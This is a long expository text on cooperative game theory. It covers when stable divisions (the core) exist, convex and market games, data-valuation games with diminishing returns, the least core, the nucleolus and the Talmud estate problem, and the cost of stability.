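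Herbert Scarf extended the idea of balance to these games in 1967. His condition is that if every group in a balanced collection can achieve an outcome, all the players together can achieve it too. Conitzer and Sandholm's example fails this condition because each pair can give both its members at least 1, but the three players together cannot give everyone 1. Scarf proved that every game that meets the condition has a non-empty core, using a step-by-step search adapted from a method for finding equilibria in two-player games. Shapley's *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (1972) gives a shorter proof based on a theorem about labelling the corners of a triangle that has been cut into smaller ones.

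Some games without free transfers fail Scarf's condition but still have a stable outcome. Bludov and Musin report that Predtetchinski and Herings later found a more flexible form of balance that is necessary and sufficient for a stable outcome to exist, under mild assumptions about what the grand coalition can achieve.

### How hard it is to tell whether a core is empty

Given a list of all the coalition values, a computer can solve the first linear program in time polynomial in the length of the list, but the list doubles with each new player. Researchers therefore study games that have a short description. How hard it is to decide whether a stable division exists in these games depends on the kind of game.

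Deng and Papadimitriou studied games on a network. The players are points, each link between two points has a weight, and a group earns the total weight of the links inside it. A weight can be negative if the two players hinder each other. Their example is cities that share the income from the highways connecting them. Game A is such a game, with links worth 50, 40 and 10.

If a group's value is the total weight of the links between its members, the core is empty exactly when the players can be divided into two sides so that the links between the sides have a negative total weight. The two sides would then earn more separately than together, so no allocation can satisfy both. If there is no such division, paying each player half the weight of their links is stable, because every group receives its own value plus half the weight of the links that leave it, and that weight is not negative.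 These payments are the Shapley value.

The test is hard to carry out because the number of ways to divide the players into two sides grows exponentially with the number of players. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether the core is empty is NP-complete for these games, and no known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. The difficulty comes from the negative links. Without them, the core is never empty, and a fast algorithm can check whether a given allocation is stable. The same results hold when the weights belong to sets of three or more players instead of pairs.

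Conitzer and Sandholm considered games in which separate groups never lose by merging. They describe a game by listing only the groups whose members create something extra by working together. Any other group earns the most it can by splitting into groups on the list. A proposed allocation is easy to check, because if any group gets less than it could earn on its own, so does one of the listed groups inside it. Deciding whether a stable allocation exists, however, is NP-complete, with or without transfers between players.

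Their proof for games with transfers uses the same double counting as in the majority game. There are two special players and $3m$ ordinary players, and certain trios of ordinary players earn 3. The ordinary players together earn $6m$ with either special player, and the two special players earn $6m$ as a pair. Putting weight 1/2 on each of these three groups shows that a stable division requires a total of at least $9m$. The players can reach that total only if the ordinary players can all split into trios that earn 3, and deciding whether they can is a well-known NP-complete problem.

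In this construction, the hard part is computing $v(N)$, the amount all the players can earn together. Once it is known, a linear program with one condition for each listed group quickly determines whether a stable division exists. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the problem remains NP-complete even with $v(N)$ known if only the grand coalition can make transfers, for example because a market institution that enforces payments would collapse if some members left.

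Even one coalition value can be hard to compute. In the games studied by Lee and colleagues, players pool their budgets to carry out indivisible tasks, and each group must solve an NP-hard planning problem to find out what it could earn. If the tasks were divisible, prices for the pooled resources would always provide a stable division. Because the tasks are indivisible, the core can be empty, as it was in one of the test cases.

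These results concern the worst case, and many actual games are easier. Lee and colleagues looked for the most profitable way to divide players into groups that no subgroup would want to leave. Their method computes a group's value only when it checks that group. With 30 players, it came within 1% of the best possible total after computing the values of 766 of about a billion possible groups.

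## Which kinds of cooperation have stable divisions

How the players produce the reward is often enough to tell whether a game has a stable division, even when this is hard to tell from the coalition values. If players become more useful as their group grows, a stable division always exists. One also exists if they pool or trade goods that can be divided into any quantity. If the players mostly duplicate one another's contributions, as data sets often do, there is usually no stable division.

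### Players who add more to larger groups

A game is convex, or supermodular, if a player's marginal contribution never falls as the group it joins grows. In Game A, player 1 adds 0 alone, 50 by joining player 2, 40 by joining player 3 and 90 by joining both. The contributions of players 2 and 3 rise in the same way, so Game A is convex. Game B is not convex, because player 1 adds 90 by joining player 2 but only 40 by joining players 2 and 3 together.

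Shapley studied these games in *Cores of convex games* (1971). If the players in a convex game join one at a time, in any order, and each receives what they add to the group's total, the resulting allocation is always stable. In Game A, the order 2, 3, 1 gives the allocation (90, 0, 10). Players 2 and 3 receive the 10 they could earn as a pair, players 1 and 2 receive 90 when they could earn 50, and players 1 and 3 receive 100 when they could earn 40.

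To prove this in general, number the players in their joining order and take any group $S$ with members $i_1<i_2<\dots<i_m$. When $i_k$ joins, the earlier members of $S$ are already there, perhaps with some outsiders. In a convex game the outsiders can't reduce what $i_k$ adds, so

$$x(S)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl[v(\{1,\dots,i_k\})-v(\{1,\dots,i_k-1\})\bigr]\;\ge\;\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl[v(\{i_1,\dots,i_k\})-v(\{i_1,\dots,i_{k-1}\})\bigr]=v(S)$$

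The first sum is the total that the members of $S$ receive. The second is the total they would have added by joining one another without the outsiders, which equals $v(S)$.

The converse is also true. Suppose that every joining order gives a stable allocation, and take any two groups $S$ and $T$. Let the players who belong to both join first, then the rest of $S$, then the rest of $T$. The members of $T$ receive $v(S\cap T)$ plus $v(S\cup T)-v(S)$, and stability requires this to be at least $v(T)$. Therefore

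$$v(S)+v(T)\le v(S\cup T)+v(S\cap T)$$

for every pair of groups, which is another way of defining a convex game.

In each of these allocations, the first player to join receives exactly their value, and so do the first two together, the first three, and so on. These $n$ equations determine all $n$ shares, so the allocation is a corner of the core. A convex game's core has no other corners. *Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023) proves this using the groups that receive exactly their value. If $S$ and $T$ are two such groups, the inequality above implies that their union and overlap also receive exactly their value. At a corner, some of these groups can therefore be arranged in a sequence that starts with the empty group and adds one player at a time, which gives a joining order.

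Every stable allocation of a convex game is therefore a weighted average of the joining-order allocations. The Shapley value weights all the orders equally, so it is stable. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, describes this value as the centre of gravity of the core's corners. The glove game has many stable sets in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, but Shapley also proved that a convex game has only one, the core.

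Games on networks without negative links are convex, because a player who joins adds the weight of their links to everyone already present, and this total never shrinks when more players are present. But convexity fails when one player can replace another. In the glove game, the first right-glove owner to join the left-glove owner adds 1, and the second adds nothing. If the players join in the order left, right, right and each receives what they add, the first right-glove owner gets the whole reward. This division is unstable because the other two players could make a pair themselves. The glove game still has a stable division, so a game doesn't have to be convex to have one.

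### Pricing what the players bring

In the glove game's stable division, each person receives the price of the glove they own, which is 1 for the left glove and 0 for a right one. Owen (1975), in *On the core of linear production games*, showed that prices give a stable division whenever players pool resources to make products in a linear way. In linear production, doubling every resource doubles every product, and players can make any quantity, including fractions.

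Suppose that product X takes 1 unit of labour and 2 of material and sells for 5, while product Y takes 2 of labour and 1 of material and sells for 4. Player 1 has 6 units of labour, player 2 has 6 units of material, and player 3 has 3 of each. Together they have 9 of each, and they earn the most by making 3 of X and 3 of Y, which sell for a total of 27.

With one more unit of labour the players could earn 28, and with one more unit of material they could earn 29. These increases, 1 for labour and 2 for material, are called shadow prices. If each player receives the value of their resources at these prices, the shares are 6, 12 and 9.

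| Group | Labour, material | Best plan | Value | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 6, 0 | Nothing | 0 | 6 |
| Player 2 | 0, 6 | Nothing | 0 | 12 |
| Player 3 | 3, 3 | 1 of X, 1 of Y | 9 | 9 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 6, 6 | 2 of X, 2 of Y | 18 | 18 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 9, 3 | 3 of Y | 12 | 15 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 3, 9 | 3 of X | 15 | 21 |
| All three | 9, 9 | 3 of X, 3 of Y | 27 | 27 |

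At these prices, the resources in one unit of X are worth 1 + 4 = 5, which is what X sells for, and the resources in one unit of Y are worth 2 + 2 = 4. A group therefore cannot make products that sell for more than its resources are worth. Its members receive what those resources are worth, so every group receives at least its value.

In general, the shadow prices solve the dual of the linear program that finds the best production plan. These prices make the total value of the resources as low as possible without any product selling for more than the resources it uses are worth. By strong duality, this total equals the most that the players can earn together, so the shares add up to $v(N)$. The shares can be found by solving one linear program for the whole group, without computing the value of any smaller group.

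The example has other stable divisions. Player 3 must receive exactly 9, because player 3 could earn 9 alone and the other two could earn the remaining 18 as a pair. Player 1 can receive anything from 3 to 12. The Shapley value is (7.5, 9, 10.5), which is not stable, because players 1 and 2 receive only 16.5 of the 18 they could earn as a pair. The game isn't convex, since player 3 adds 12 by joining player 1 but only 9 by joining players 1 and 2.

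### Markets

In their paper on market games, Shapley and Shubik considered traders who each start with some goods and can exchange them for money. A group's value is the most that its members' goods can be worth to them in total after they trade among themselves. The goods can be divided into any quantity, and each trader's valuation is concave, which means that the average of two bundles is worth at least the average of their values. This holds, for example, if each extra loaf of bread is worth a little less than the one before.

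Every such market has a stable division. Suppose traders divide their time among groups according to a timetable, as in the Bondareva–Shapley condition. In each group, a trader would end up with some bundle of goods. If everyone trades together instead, each trader can receive the average of those bundles, weighted by time. There are exactly enough goods because each trader's weights add to 1. Since valuations are concave, these average bundles are worth at least as much as the traders would earn under the timetable. No timetable can therefore earn the traders more than trading all together, so the game is balanced. Removing some traders leaves another market, so the game is also totally balanced.

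Shapley and Shubik also showed that every totally balanced game arises from such a market. They treated each player's time as a good and gave each player one unit of their own time. The value of a bundle of different people's time is the most its owner could earn by using it to run the original groups part time. In a totally balanced game, no group gains by splitting its members' time among smaller groups, so each group of traders earns what it earned in the original game.

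A market that has a core may still have no stable set. Shapley and Shubik showed this by turning a ten-player game without a stable set, found by William Lucas, into a market with ten traders, ten goods and money.

Coalition values alone do not determine prices either. In a competitive equilibrium, prices make supply equal demand for every good when each trader buys the best bundle they can afford. Shapley and Shubik (1975), in *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games*, showed that for any outcome in the core of a market game, some market with the same coalition values has that outcome as its only competitive one. In another market with the same values, every outcome in the core is competitive. So an analyst who knows only what each group could earn can't tell which stable division the market would reach.

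### Buyers and sellers

Houses cannot be split among several buyers, so the averaging argument does not apply to them directly. Shapley and Shubik, in *The Assignment Game I*, proved that a market for houses nevertheless has a stable division if each seller has one house and each buyer wants one. This is their example, in thousands of dollars:

| House | Worth to its seller | Worth to buyer 1 | Worth to buyer 2 | Worth to buyer 3 |
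|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | 18 | 23 | 26 | 20 |
| House 2 | 15 | 22 | 24 | 21 |
| House 3 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 17 |

The gain from a sale is the difference between what the house is worth to the buyer and what it is worth to the seller. The total gain is largest, at 8 + 6 + 2 = 16, when buyer 2 takes house 1, buyer 3 takes house 2 and buyer 1 takes house 3. Suppose the houses are priced at 22, 20.5 and 19. Buyer 1 would gain 1, 1.5 or 2 from the three houses and so chooses the third. Buyer 2 gains most from the first, and buyer 3 gains only from the second. These choices produce the largest total gain, and no buyer and seller could both gain by making a different deal.

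Shapley and Shubik showed that the stable divisions are exactly those that such prices produce. These divisions are also the solutions, or shadow prices, of the dual of a linear program for finding the best matching. That program allows fractions, such as half a house for each of two buyers, but its highest total can always be reached with whole houses, so the shadow prices divide a total that the buyers and sellers can actually achieve.

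These markets always have a stable division but are generally not convex. A seller's marginal contribution to a group never falls when a buyer joins and never rises when another seller joins. Although the sellers compete with one another, their stable gains tend to rise and fall together. In the example, the lowest stable prices are 21, 20 and 19, and the highest are 23, 21 and 20. Of all the stable prices, the lowest are best for every buyer and worst for every seller, and the highest are the reverse. The sellers' total gain is 8 at the lowest prices and 12 at the highest.

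A player can receive nothing in the core and still affect other players' shares. Shapley and Shubik's other example is the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's market with eight sellers of identical horses and ten buyers. Five horses are sold, all at the same price, which is between \$21 and \$21.50. The buyer with the sixth-highest valuation, \$21, buys nothing and receives nothing. But if that buyer left, the lowest stable price would drop to \$20, which could cost the sellers money. The sellers might therefore be willing to pay the buyer to stay, but the core includes no such payment.

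### How the core shrinks as traders multiply

In the labour and material example, player 1 could receive anything from 3 to 12, although the shadow prices gave exactly 6. Adding a second copy of every player leaves 6 as the only possibility. The six players have 18 units of each resource and can earn 54. The two copies of player 3 still need at least 9 each, which leaves at most 36 for the other four. Those four could earn 36 on their own, so they must share exactly 36.

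Two labour owners and one material owner have 12 units of labour and 6 of material, enough to make 6 of Y and earn 24. That leaves at most 12 of the total 36 for the other material owner. One labour owner and two material owners can make 6 of X and earn 30, which leaves at most 6 for the other labour owner. These limits apply whichever owner is left out, so the four shares can add up to 36 only if each labour owner receives 6 and each material owner receives 12, the shares given by the shadow prices. With only one owner of each type, no unequal groups could form to rule out the other divisions.

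Owen proved that as the number of copies grows, the core of any linear production game shrinks to the divisions that competitive prices produce. Except in certain degenerate cases, it reaches them after a finite number of copies.

For exchange economies, where people trade goods they already own, the idea goes back to Edgeworth, who added identical traders to each side of a market. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf turned his argument into a general theorem in 1963. As Starr (2010) states it, if an allocation stays in the core no matter how many copies of each trader there are, it is a competitive equilibrium. The theorem requires, among other things, that traders prefer mixed bundles to extremes and start with some of every good.

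Competitive equilibria are always in the core. Suppose a group could trade among its members so that each got a bundle they preferred to their equilibrium bundle. No member could have afforded the preferred bundle at the equilibrium prices, or they would have bought it. Together, the new bundles would then cost more than the group's original goods, which is impossible because they consist of the same goods.

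With any finite number of traders, the core usually contains allocations besides the competitive equilibria. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, removed them by representing the traders as points on a line, so that no single trader influences the market. In that model, the core and the competitive equilibria are the same. Aumann compared this to treating a fluid as continuous although it consists of molecules, and warned that the model would not suit a market with a participant as large as General Motors.

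Aumann and Shapley (1970) proved in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* that when every player is negligible, the core of many games consists of a single outcome, which is also the Shapley value. One of their conditions is that a group with twice as much of every kind of player earns twice as much. Markets can meet this condition, but data sets usually can't, because a second copy of a data set adds little to the first.

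### Resources that come only in whole units

In *From Individual to Shared Ownership*, Yu, Araldo and colleagues (2026) used Owen's method to divide the gains from a solar plant that three data-centre operators would build together. The plant can have any capacity, and its electricity is worth more if the operators use it than if they sell it to the grid. Each operator contributes its demand for electricity in each hour. The shadow price for an hour is the value of one more unit of demand in that hour, so operators earn more if they need power when the plant's output is most valuable.

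With a government subsidy, the plant would save the operators \$30.113 million compared with buying all their power from the grid. Shares of \$10.954 million, \$10.698 million and \$8.461 million are stable. However, the three would save \$30.102 million if each built its own plant, so cooperation adds only about \$11,000. In any stable division, each operator receives at least what it could save alone and at most about \$11,000 more. Yu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the timing of demand, as operators have only a weak tendency to need less power when others need more.

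The method works because the operators can choose any capacity. In the example from Lee and colleagues with three players and an indivisible item, each player has a budget of 2, and the item costs 4 and brings a profit of 4, so any two players can afford it. If the players could buy fractions, one player could buy half an item, two could buy one and three could buy one and a half. Groups of one, two and three players would then have values of 2, 4 and 6, and a share of 2 each would be stable.

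If the players have to buy whole items, any two can still earn 4, but all three together can earn no more than that. The restriction lowers what the three can earn without lowering what a pair can earn, so some pair always has a reason to leave and the core is empty, as in the majority game.

The same reasoning explains why the assignment game has a stable division even though houses are indivisible. If allowing fractions would not raise the whole group's total reward, the shadow prices for divisible resources still give a stable division. Under those prices, each group receives at least what it could earn with fractions, and it can't earn more than that with whole units.

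Some other games with whole units also have stable divisions, though the shares may look surprising. In another example by Lee and colleagues, players 1 and 2 have profitable projects but a budget of only 1 each, while player 3 has a budget of 10 and no projects. Together they earn 10. Player 3 can earn 8 with either of the others, so each of those pairs must receive at least 8. That leaves at most 2 each for players 1 and 2, so player 3 must receive at least 6. The division (2, 2, 6) is stable.

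When the whole group has no stable division, the players can split into smaller groups that do, and Lee and colleagues' method searches for the most profitable split of this kind. This stability is weaker than the core's because members of different groups may still gain by joining up. Splitting can also reduce the total reward. Suppose three players earn nothing alone, 10 in any pair and 12 together. Giving every pair at least 10 would take a total of at least 15, so the whole group has no stable division. The best split into stable groups is one pair and one person alone, which earns 10, nearly 17% less than the three would earn together.

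The loss was much smaller in Lee and colleagues' tests, where players pooled budgets to choose among 50 items. Only one of the cases they solved exactly had any loss, and it was 3 out of 5,609. They also computed the Shapley value in 146 groups that had stable divisions. It was stable in 118 of them, but in none of the groups with seven or more players. Where it was unstable, no subgroup's deficit exceeded 0.232% of the whole group's value.

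### Diminishing returns

A game is submodular if a member's marginal contribution never rises as the group grows, the opposite of a convex game. Suppose each of three data sets is worth 60 alone, any two are worth 80 together, and all three are worth 90, because they overlap heavily. The first data set adds 60, the second 20 and the third 10.

No stable share can exceed a player's leave-one-out credit, which is 10 for each data set. The three shares can therefore total at most 30, but there are 90 to distribute, so the core is empty. Each data set would also need at least the 60 it is worth alone, for a total of 180.

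A submodular game has an empty core unless it is additive, meaning that each player adds the same amount to every group. To prove this, suppose that $x$ is a stable allocation, and let the players join in the order $1,2,\dots,n$. Each player adds at least as much on joining as they would if they joined last, so

$$v(N)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[v(\{1,\dots,i\})-v(\{1,\dots,i-1\})\bigr]\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i=v(N)$$

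The second inequality is the leave-one-out ceiling. Since the chain begins and ends with $v(N)$, every step must be an equality, so each player adds as much on joining as they would by joining last. This holds for every order, so a player adds the same amount, $v(\{i\})$, to any group they join, and the game is additive. The only stable division then pays each player $i$ their $v(\{i\})$.

The markets described earlier also had diminishing returns, but these applied to goods. An extra loaf was worth less to someone who already had plenty, who could trade it to someone who valued it more. In the data example, the players themselves duplicate one another, and no trade can make the duplicated information useful.

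Much of machine learning resembles the data example. If the value is a model's accuracy, as in the games that Yan and Procaccia study, it cannot exceed 100%. The first examples of a pattern also usually improve a model more than later ones. Features often overlap too. A person's postcode, income and house price all carry some of the same information, so a model with two of them gains little from the third.

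The core can be empty even if returns don't diminish at every step. A stable division requires the leave-one-out credits to add up to at least $v(N)$. If 10,000 images raise a model's accuracy 40 percentage points above guessing, removing a single image would have to lower accuracy by at least 0.004 points on average. When the last images add less than the average image, the core is empty.

Some features are exceptions because they work only in combination. For example, a model that predicts whether two people have the same birthday needs both dates, and either date alone is useless. Such features have rising marginal contributions, like the players in Game A. Many real problems combine overlapping features with complementary ones, and then checking the balance condition is the only way to tell whether a stable division exists.

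Contributors may stay together even when the core is empty. Three owners whose data sets are worth 60 each could earn 180 separately only if all three could sell a model for 60 at the same time. If their only buyer needs a single model, they cannot all earn 60, and a group's value depends on what the others do. In that case, the empty core means only that no division of the joint model's accuracy can give every group as much as it could achieve alone.

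### Sharing a cost

The result reverses if the players share a cost instead of a reward. Suppose renting a server costs 60 for one firm, 80 for two and 90 for three. A division of the cost is stable if no group pays more than it would by itself, so the core inequalities point the other way. Each firm must pay at least the 10 that it adds to the others' bill, and at most the 60 it would pay alone. Any division of the 90 within these limits is stable, including 30 each.

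With the same numbers that left the data sets without a stable division, the firms have many, because their savings form a convex game. Compared with renting separately, one firm saves nothing, two save 40 and three save 90, so each new firm adds more to the savings than the one before. If the firms join one at a time and each pays what it adds to the bill, they pay 60, 20 and 10. This division is stable, and so is the one produced by any other joining order. Whenever each player's addition to the cost falls or stays the same as the group grows, the savings are convex and the Shapley value of the costs is stable too.

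Some shared costs do not follow this pattern. Suppose two power stations cost 2 each to build. Household A can connect only to the first, for 2, and household C only to the second, for 1. Household B can connect to the first for 2 or to the second for 1. Adding A to B raises the total cost by 3, from 3 to 6, because they can share the first station. Adding A to B and C raises it by 4, from 4 to 8, because it costs less for B to share the second station with C. A adds more to the cost of the larger group, so the savings are not convex. But if A pays 4 and B and C pay 2 each, no group pays more than it would on its own.

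## The least core and the nucleolus

When the core is empty, every division pays some group less than it could earn without the others. The shortfall may still be small, and a pair that would gain 1 by leaving is less likely to go than a pair that would gain 40. One response to an empty core is therefore to tolerate deficits up to some limit $\varepsilon$. An allocation is in the $\varepsilon$-core if

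$$x(S)\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every group } S \text{ except } N \text{ and the empty group}$$

Shapley and Shubik (1966), in *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*, introduced this idea for markets where the core can be empty because traders may prefer extremes to mixtures. They showed that such a market still has an approximately stable outcome if it has enough traders.

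### The smallest possible limit

If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, the $\varepsilon$-core always contains an allocation. Lowering the limit shrinks it, and the least core is what remains at the lowest limit that any allocation can meet. A linear program finds it:

$$\text{minimise } \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to } x(N)=v(N),\quad x(S)+\varepsilon\ge v(S)\ \text{ for every other non-empty group } S$$

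In Game B, the three pairs must receive at least $90-\varepsilon$, $80-\varepsilon$ and $60-\varepsilon$. As before, the pairs' shares add up to 200, so $200\ge 230-3\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ is at least 10. When $\varepsilon=10$, the minimums also add up to 200, so the pairs must receive exactly 80, 70 and 50. Only the allocation (50, 30, 20) gives them these amounts. Every pair is then 10 short, whereas the equal split leaves players 1 and 2 about 23 short and the Shapley value leaves them about 17 short.

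In a game with stable divisions, the lowest limit can be negative. In Game A it is −25, so some allocations give every group at least 25 more than its value. The program Yan and Procaccia use also includes the inequality for $N$, which stops $\varepsilon$ from going below 0, so their least core is the whole core whenever the core is non-empty. An example below shows how this difference affects the shares.

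### Exit costs and subsidies

The limit $\varepsilon$ has two common interpretations. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* describes the $\varepsilon$-core as the result of subtracting $\varepsilon$ from what each group can earn, as if the group lost that amount by leaving. In Game B, (50, 30, 20) would be stable if a departing pair lost at least 10 in legal fees or wasted time. In a variant, the loss applies to each departing player separately, so 5 per player would be enough.

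Yan and Procaccia interpret $\varepsilon$ as a subsidy, the smallest amount that would bring the allocation into the core if every group received it on top of its share. The subsidies overlap, so $\varepsilon$ is not the total amount paid. In Game B, giving each player an extra 5 raises every pair's share by 10 and costs 15 in total.

For the three overlapping data sets, worth 60 alone, 80 in pairs and 90 together, the constraints on single players determine the least core. Each player must receive at least $60-\varepsilon$ and they have 90 to share, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 30. The least core therefore gives each owner 30, half of what the data set is worth alone, and each pair receives 20 less than it is worth.

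Calling this division stable would be misleading. Every game has a least core, so belonging to it is no evidence that the players will stay. That depends on how large $\varepsilon$ is compared with what the groups could earn and what they would lose by leaving. A loss of 10 might well deter a pair that could earn 90. If the owners can sell their data separately, only a severe penalty would hold them to shares of 30, and the penalty rather than the division would then be keeping them together. Anyone who reports least-core shares should therefore report the deficit too.

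### Beyond the largest deficit

The least core depends only on the worst-treated groups. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, also takes the other groups into account. Each allocation has a list of all groups' deficits, ordered from largest to smallest. When two allocations are compared, the better one has the smaller deficit at the first place where their lists differ. The nucleolus is the allocation for which no other allocation is better by this comparison.

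Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019) prove in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* that exactly one allocation has this property. Suppose two different allocations had equally good lists. Halfway between them, each group's deficit is the average of its two deficits. If different groups had the largest deficit under the two allocations, fewer groups would have it at the halfway point, so the halfway allocation would be better than both. If the same groups had it, the same reasoning applies to the next largest deficit. The groups can't be the same at every step, because then each one-player group's deficit, and so each player's share, would be the same in both allocations.

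The nucleolus, when chosen from all allocations, is always in the least core, and it is in the core if the core is non-empty. Schmeidler's original version considered only allocations that give each player at least what they could earn alone, and the three data sets have no such allocation. *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts* (Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, 1977) showed that the original version is also in the least core if a player who joins a group always adds at least what they could earn alone.

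Solving a sequence of linear programs gives the nucleolus. The first program minimises the largest deficit of any group. Each later program holds constant the deficits that equalled the previous minimum in every solution, then minimises the largest deficit among the remaining groups. The sequence ends when only one allocation is left.

Finding the nucleolus of Game A takes two linear programs. Player 3 receives $x_3$ more than they could earn alone, while players 1 and 2 together receive $50-x_3$ more than their value as a pair. The smaller of these amounts is largest when $x_3=25$, where both equal 25, so the first program's minimum is −25. Player 2 can still receive anything from 25 to 35, with player 1 taking the rest of the remaining 75. The second program considers the four other groups, which receive $x_2$, $75-x_2$, $60-x_2$ and $15+x_2$ more than their values. The smallest of these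 amounts is largest when $x_2=30$, so the nucleolus is (45, 30, 25). This equals the Shapley value of Game A. In Game B, the nucleolus is (50, 30, 20), which differs from the Shapley value.

A test by Elon Kohlberg, described by Iñarra and colleagues, checks whether a proposed allocation is the nucleolus without solving the programs. It uses the balanced collections of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. The test starts with the groups that have the largest deficit and adds the rest in stages, in decreasing order of deficit. The allocation is the nucleolus exactly when the collection is balanced at every stage. In a balanced collection, the weighted total of the groups' shares is always $v(N)$, so a transfer that helps one of the groups must hurt another.

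The number of programs depends on which groups each round sets aside. *On the Complexity of Nucleolus Computation for Bipartite b-Matching Games* (2021) describes the original scheme, for which the best general limit on the number of programs grows exponentially with the number of players. Other versions also set aside every group whose total share can no longer change. Each round then removes at least one degree of freedom, so $n-1$ programs are enough, as *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* (2025) states. *A General Framework for Computing the Nucleolus Via Dynamic Programming* (2020) proves that a scheme that tracks only some of these groups still ends at the nucleolus.

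Each program still has a condition for nearly every group, and computing the nucleolus is NP-hard in general. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) reduces the task to repeatedly finding the most underpaid group among those whose total share can still change. If that search is fast, so is computing the nucleolus. Otherwise, large games require approximations, such as the sampling methods described later.

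### Dividing an estate

The best-known use of the nucleolus is a problem in the Talmud, the compendium of Jewish law. A man dies with debts of 100, 200 and 300 and leaves too little to pay them. Schecter (2012), in *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*, gives the Talmud's answers for three sizes of estate:

| Estate | Creditor 1 (claim 100) | Creditor 2 (claim 200) | Creditor 3 (claim 300) |
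|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The creditors split the smallest estate equally and the largest in proportion to their claims, but the division of the middle estate follows neither rule. Commentators argued about it for centuries, and one modern scholar suggested it was a copying error.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler solved the problem in 1985 by treating it as a game. A group's value is whatever would remain of the estate after all the other creditors took their full claims, or 0 if nothing would remain. With an estate of 200, creditors 2 and 3 as a pair have a value of 100, and every other pair or single creditor has a value of 0. The division (50, 75, 75) gives both creditor 1 and that pair a surplus of 50 over their values. A transfer between creditor 1 and the pair would reduce one of these surpluses. A transfer between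 creditors 2 and 3 would reduce one of their individual surpluses of 75, which are the next smallest. So this division is the nucleolus, and the divisions in the other two rows of the table are the nucleoli of their games.

Aumann later recalled that they had tried the Shapley value first, without success. When one of them suggested the nucleolus, the other objected that the sages could not have thought of such a sophisticated modern idea.

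A simpler explanation comes from another passage in the Talmud, in which two people hold a garment and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes half to the first, and they split the disputed half equally, which gives them three quarters and one quarter. Aumann and Maschler proved that every estate problem has exactly one division that agrees with this rule for every pair of creditors, and that this division is the nucleolus. For example, creditors 2 and 3 together receive 250 from the estate of 300. Creditor 2 claims 200 and so concedes 50 to creditor 3, who concedes nothing. Splitting the other 200 equally gives them 100 and 150, as in the table.

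The estate games all have stable divisions, and usually many of them. Here the nucleolus chooses among divisions that no group could upset, which is a different problem from the one it solves in Game B.

### Choosing one allocation

A rule for assigning credit has to give each player a single share. The least core does this in Game B, where it contains only one allocation. With the estate of 300, however, it fixes creditor 1's share at 50 but allows creditor 2's share to be anything from 50 to 150. Without a further rule, creditor 2's share would depend on which solution the software happened to return.

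Yan and Procaccia choose the allocation in the least core with the smallest sum of squared shares, which they call the egalitarian least core. Because the total is fixed, this is also the allocation in the least core closest to an equal split. Finding it takes only one more optimisation after the linear program, while the nucleolus may take many. For the estate of 300 it gives (50, 125, 125), compared with (50, 100, 150) for the nucleolus. But if the program doesn't allow $\varepsilon$ to be negative, the least core is the whole core, and the same rule gives each creditor 100, which repays creditor 1 in full but creditor 3 only a third of the debt.

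The two rules also differ in how they credit what a player contributes independently of the others. Suppose creditor 2 adds 100 of their own money to any group they join, including the grand coalition. The nucleolus changes from (50, 100, 150) to (50, 200, 150), so creditor 2 gets back exactly what they added. The smallest-norm choice, with negative $\varepsilon$ allowed, changes from (50, 125, 125) to (50, 175, 175), which gives half of creditor 2's money to creditor 3. This is hard to defend if the shares are payments, but it matters less if they are rough importance scores and the aim is to avoid unequal scores that the deficits don't require.

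*Nucleoli as maximizers of collective satisfaction functions* (Sudhölter and Peleg, 1998) quotes Maschler on a weakness of the nucleolus: "It is the lexicographic order that is hard to motivate." An arbitrator could justify the nucleolus, he noted, by telling the worst-treated groups that nothing more can be done for them and then turning to the next worst-treated. But the nucleolus gives absolute priority to the largest deficit, even if letting that deficit rise slightly would greatly reduce many others.

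Sudhölter and Peleg answered with a comparison that economists use for incomes. In one of their examples, three players share 12, player 1 can earn 6 with either of the others, and all other smaller groups earn nothing. From smallest to largest, the groups' surpluses are 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 8 under the equal split, and 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6 under the nucleolus, (6, 3, 3). If we add up each list from the left, the running total for the nucleolus is never lower and is sometimes higher. Sudhölter and Peleg proved that no allocation in any game beats the nucleolus in this sense. But their comparison often leaves several allocations unbeaten, so it doesn't fully justify choosing the nucleolus. The example also shows that the nucleolus evens out the surpluses of the groups the players could form, rather than the players' own shares as the equal split does.

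### Paying the players to stay

An outsider who wants the players to stay together could remove the deficits by offering extra money on the condition that nobody leaves. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, call the smallest sufficient payment the cost of stability. In Game B the reward is 15 too small to satisfy every pair, so the cost of stability is 15 and the shares become (55, 35, 25).

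Adding $\varepsilon$ to every player's least-core share always removes the deficits, so the cost is at most $n\varepsilon$. In Game B, the cost is half that limit because each pair benefits from two players' extra money. In the example with three data sets, the cost is the full 3 × 30 = 90, so the outsider would have to double the reward.

The cost can exceed the reward even if separate groups never lose by merging. Suppose there are seven players and seven trios, each player belongs to three of the trios, and any two trios share exactly one member. A group wins a prize of 1 if it contains one of the trios. Every trio must receive at least 1, and adding up the trios' shares counts each player three times, so the players need at least 7/3 in total. Paying each player 1/3 is enough, so the outside cost is 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. Bachrach and colleagues proved that when groups never lose by merging,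 the cost is at most $\sqrt n-1$ times the reward for $n$ players, or nine times for 100 players. They used larger versions of the seven-player example to show that this limit can't be improved much.

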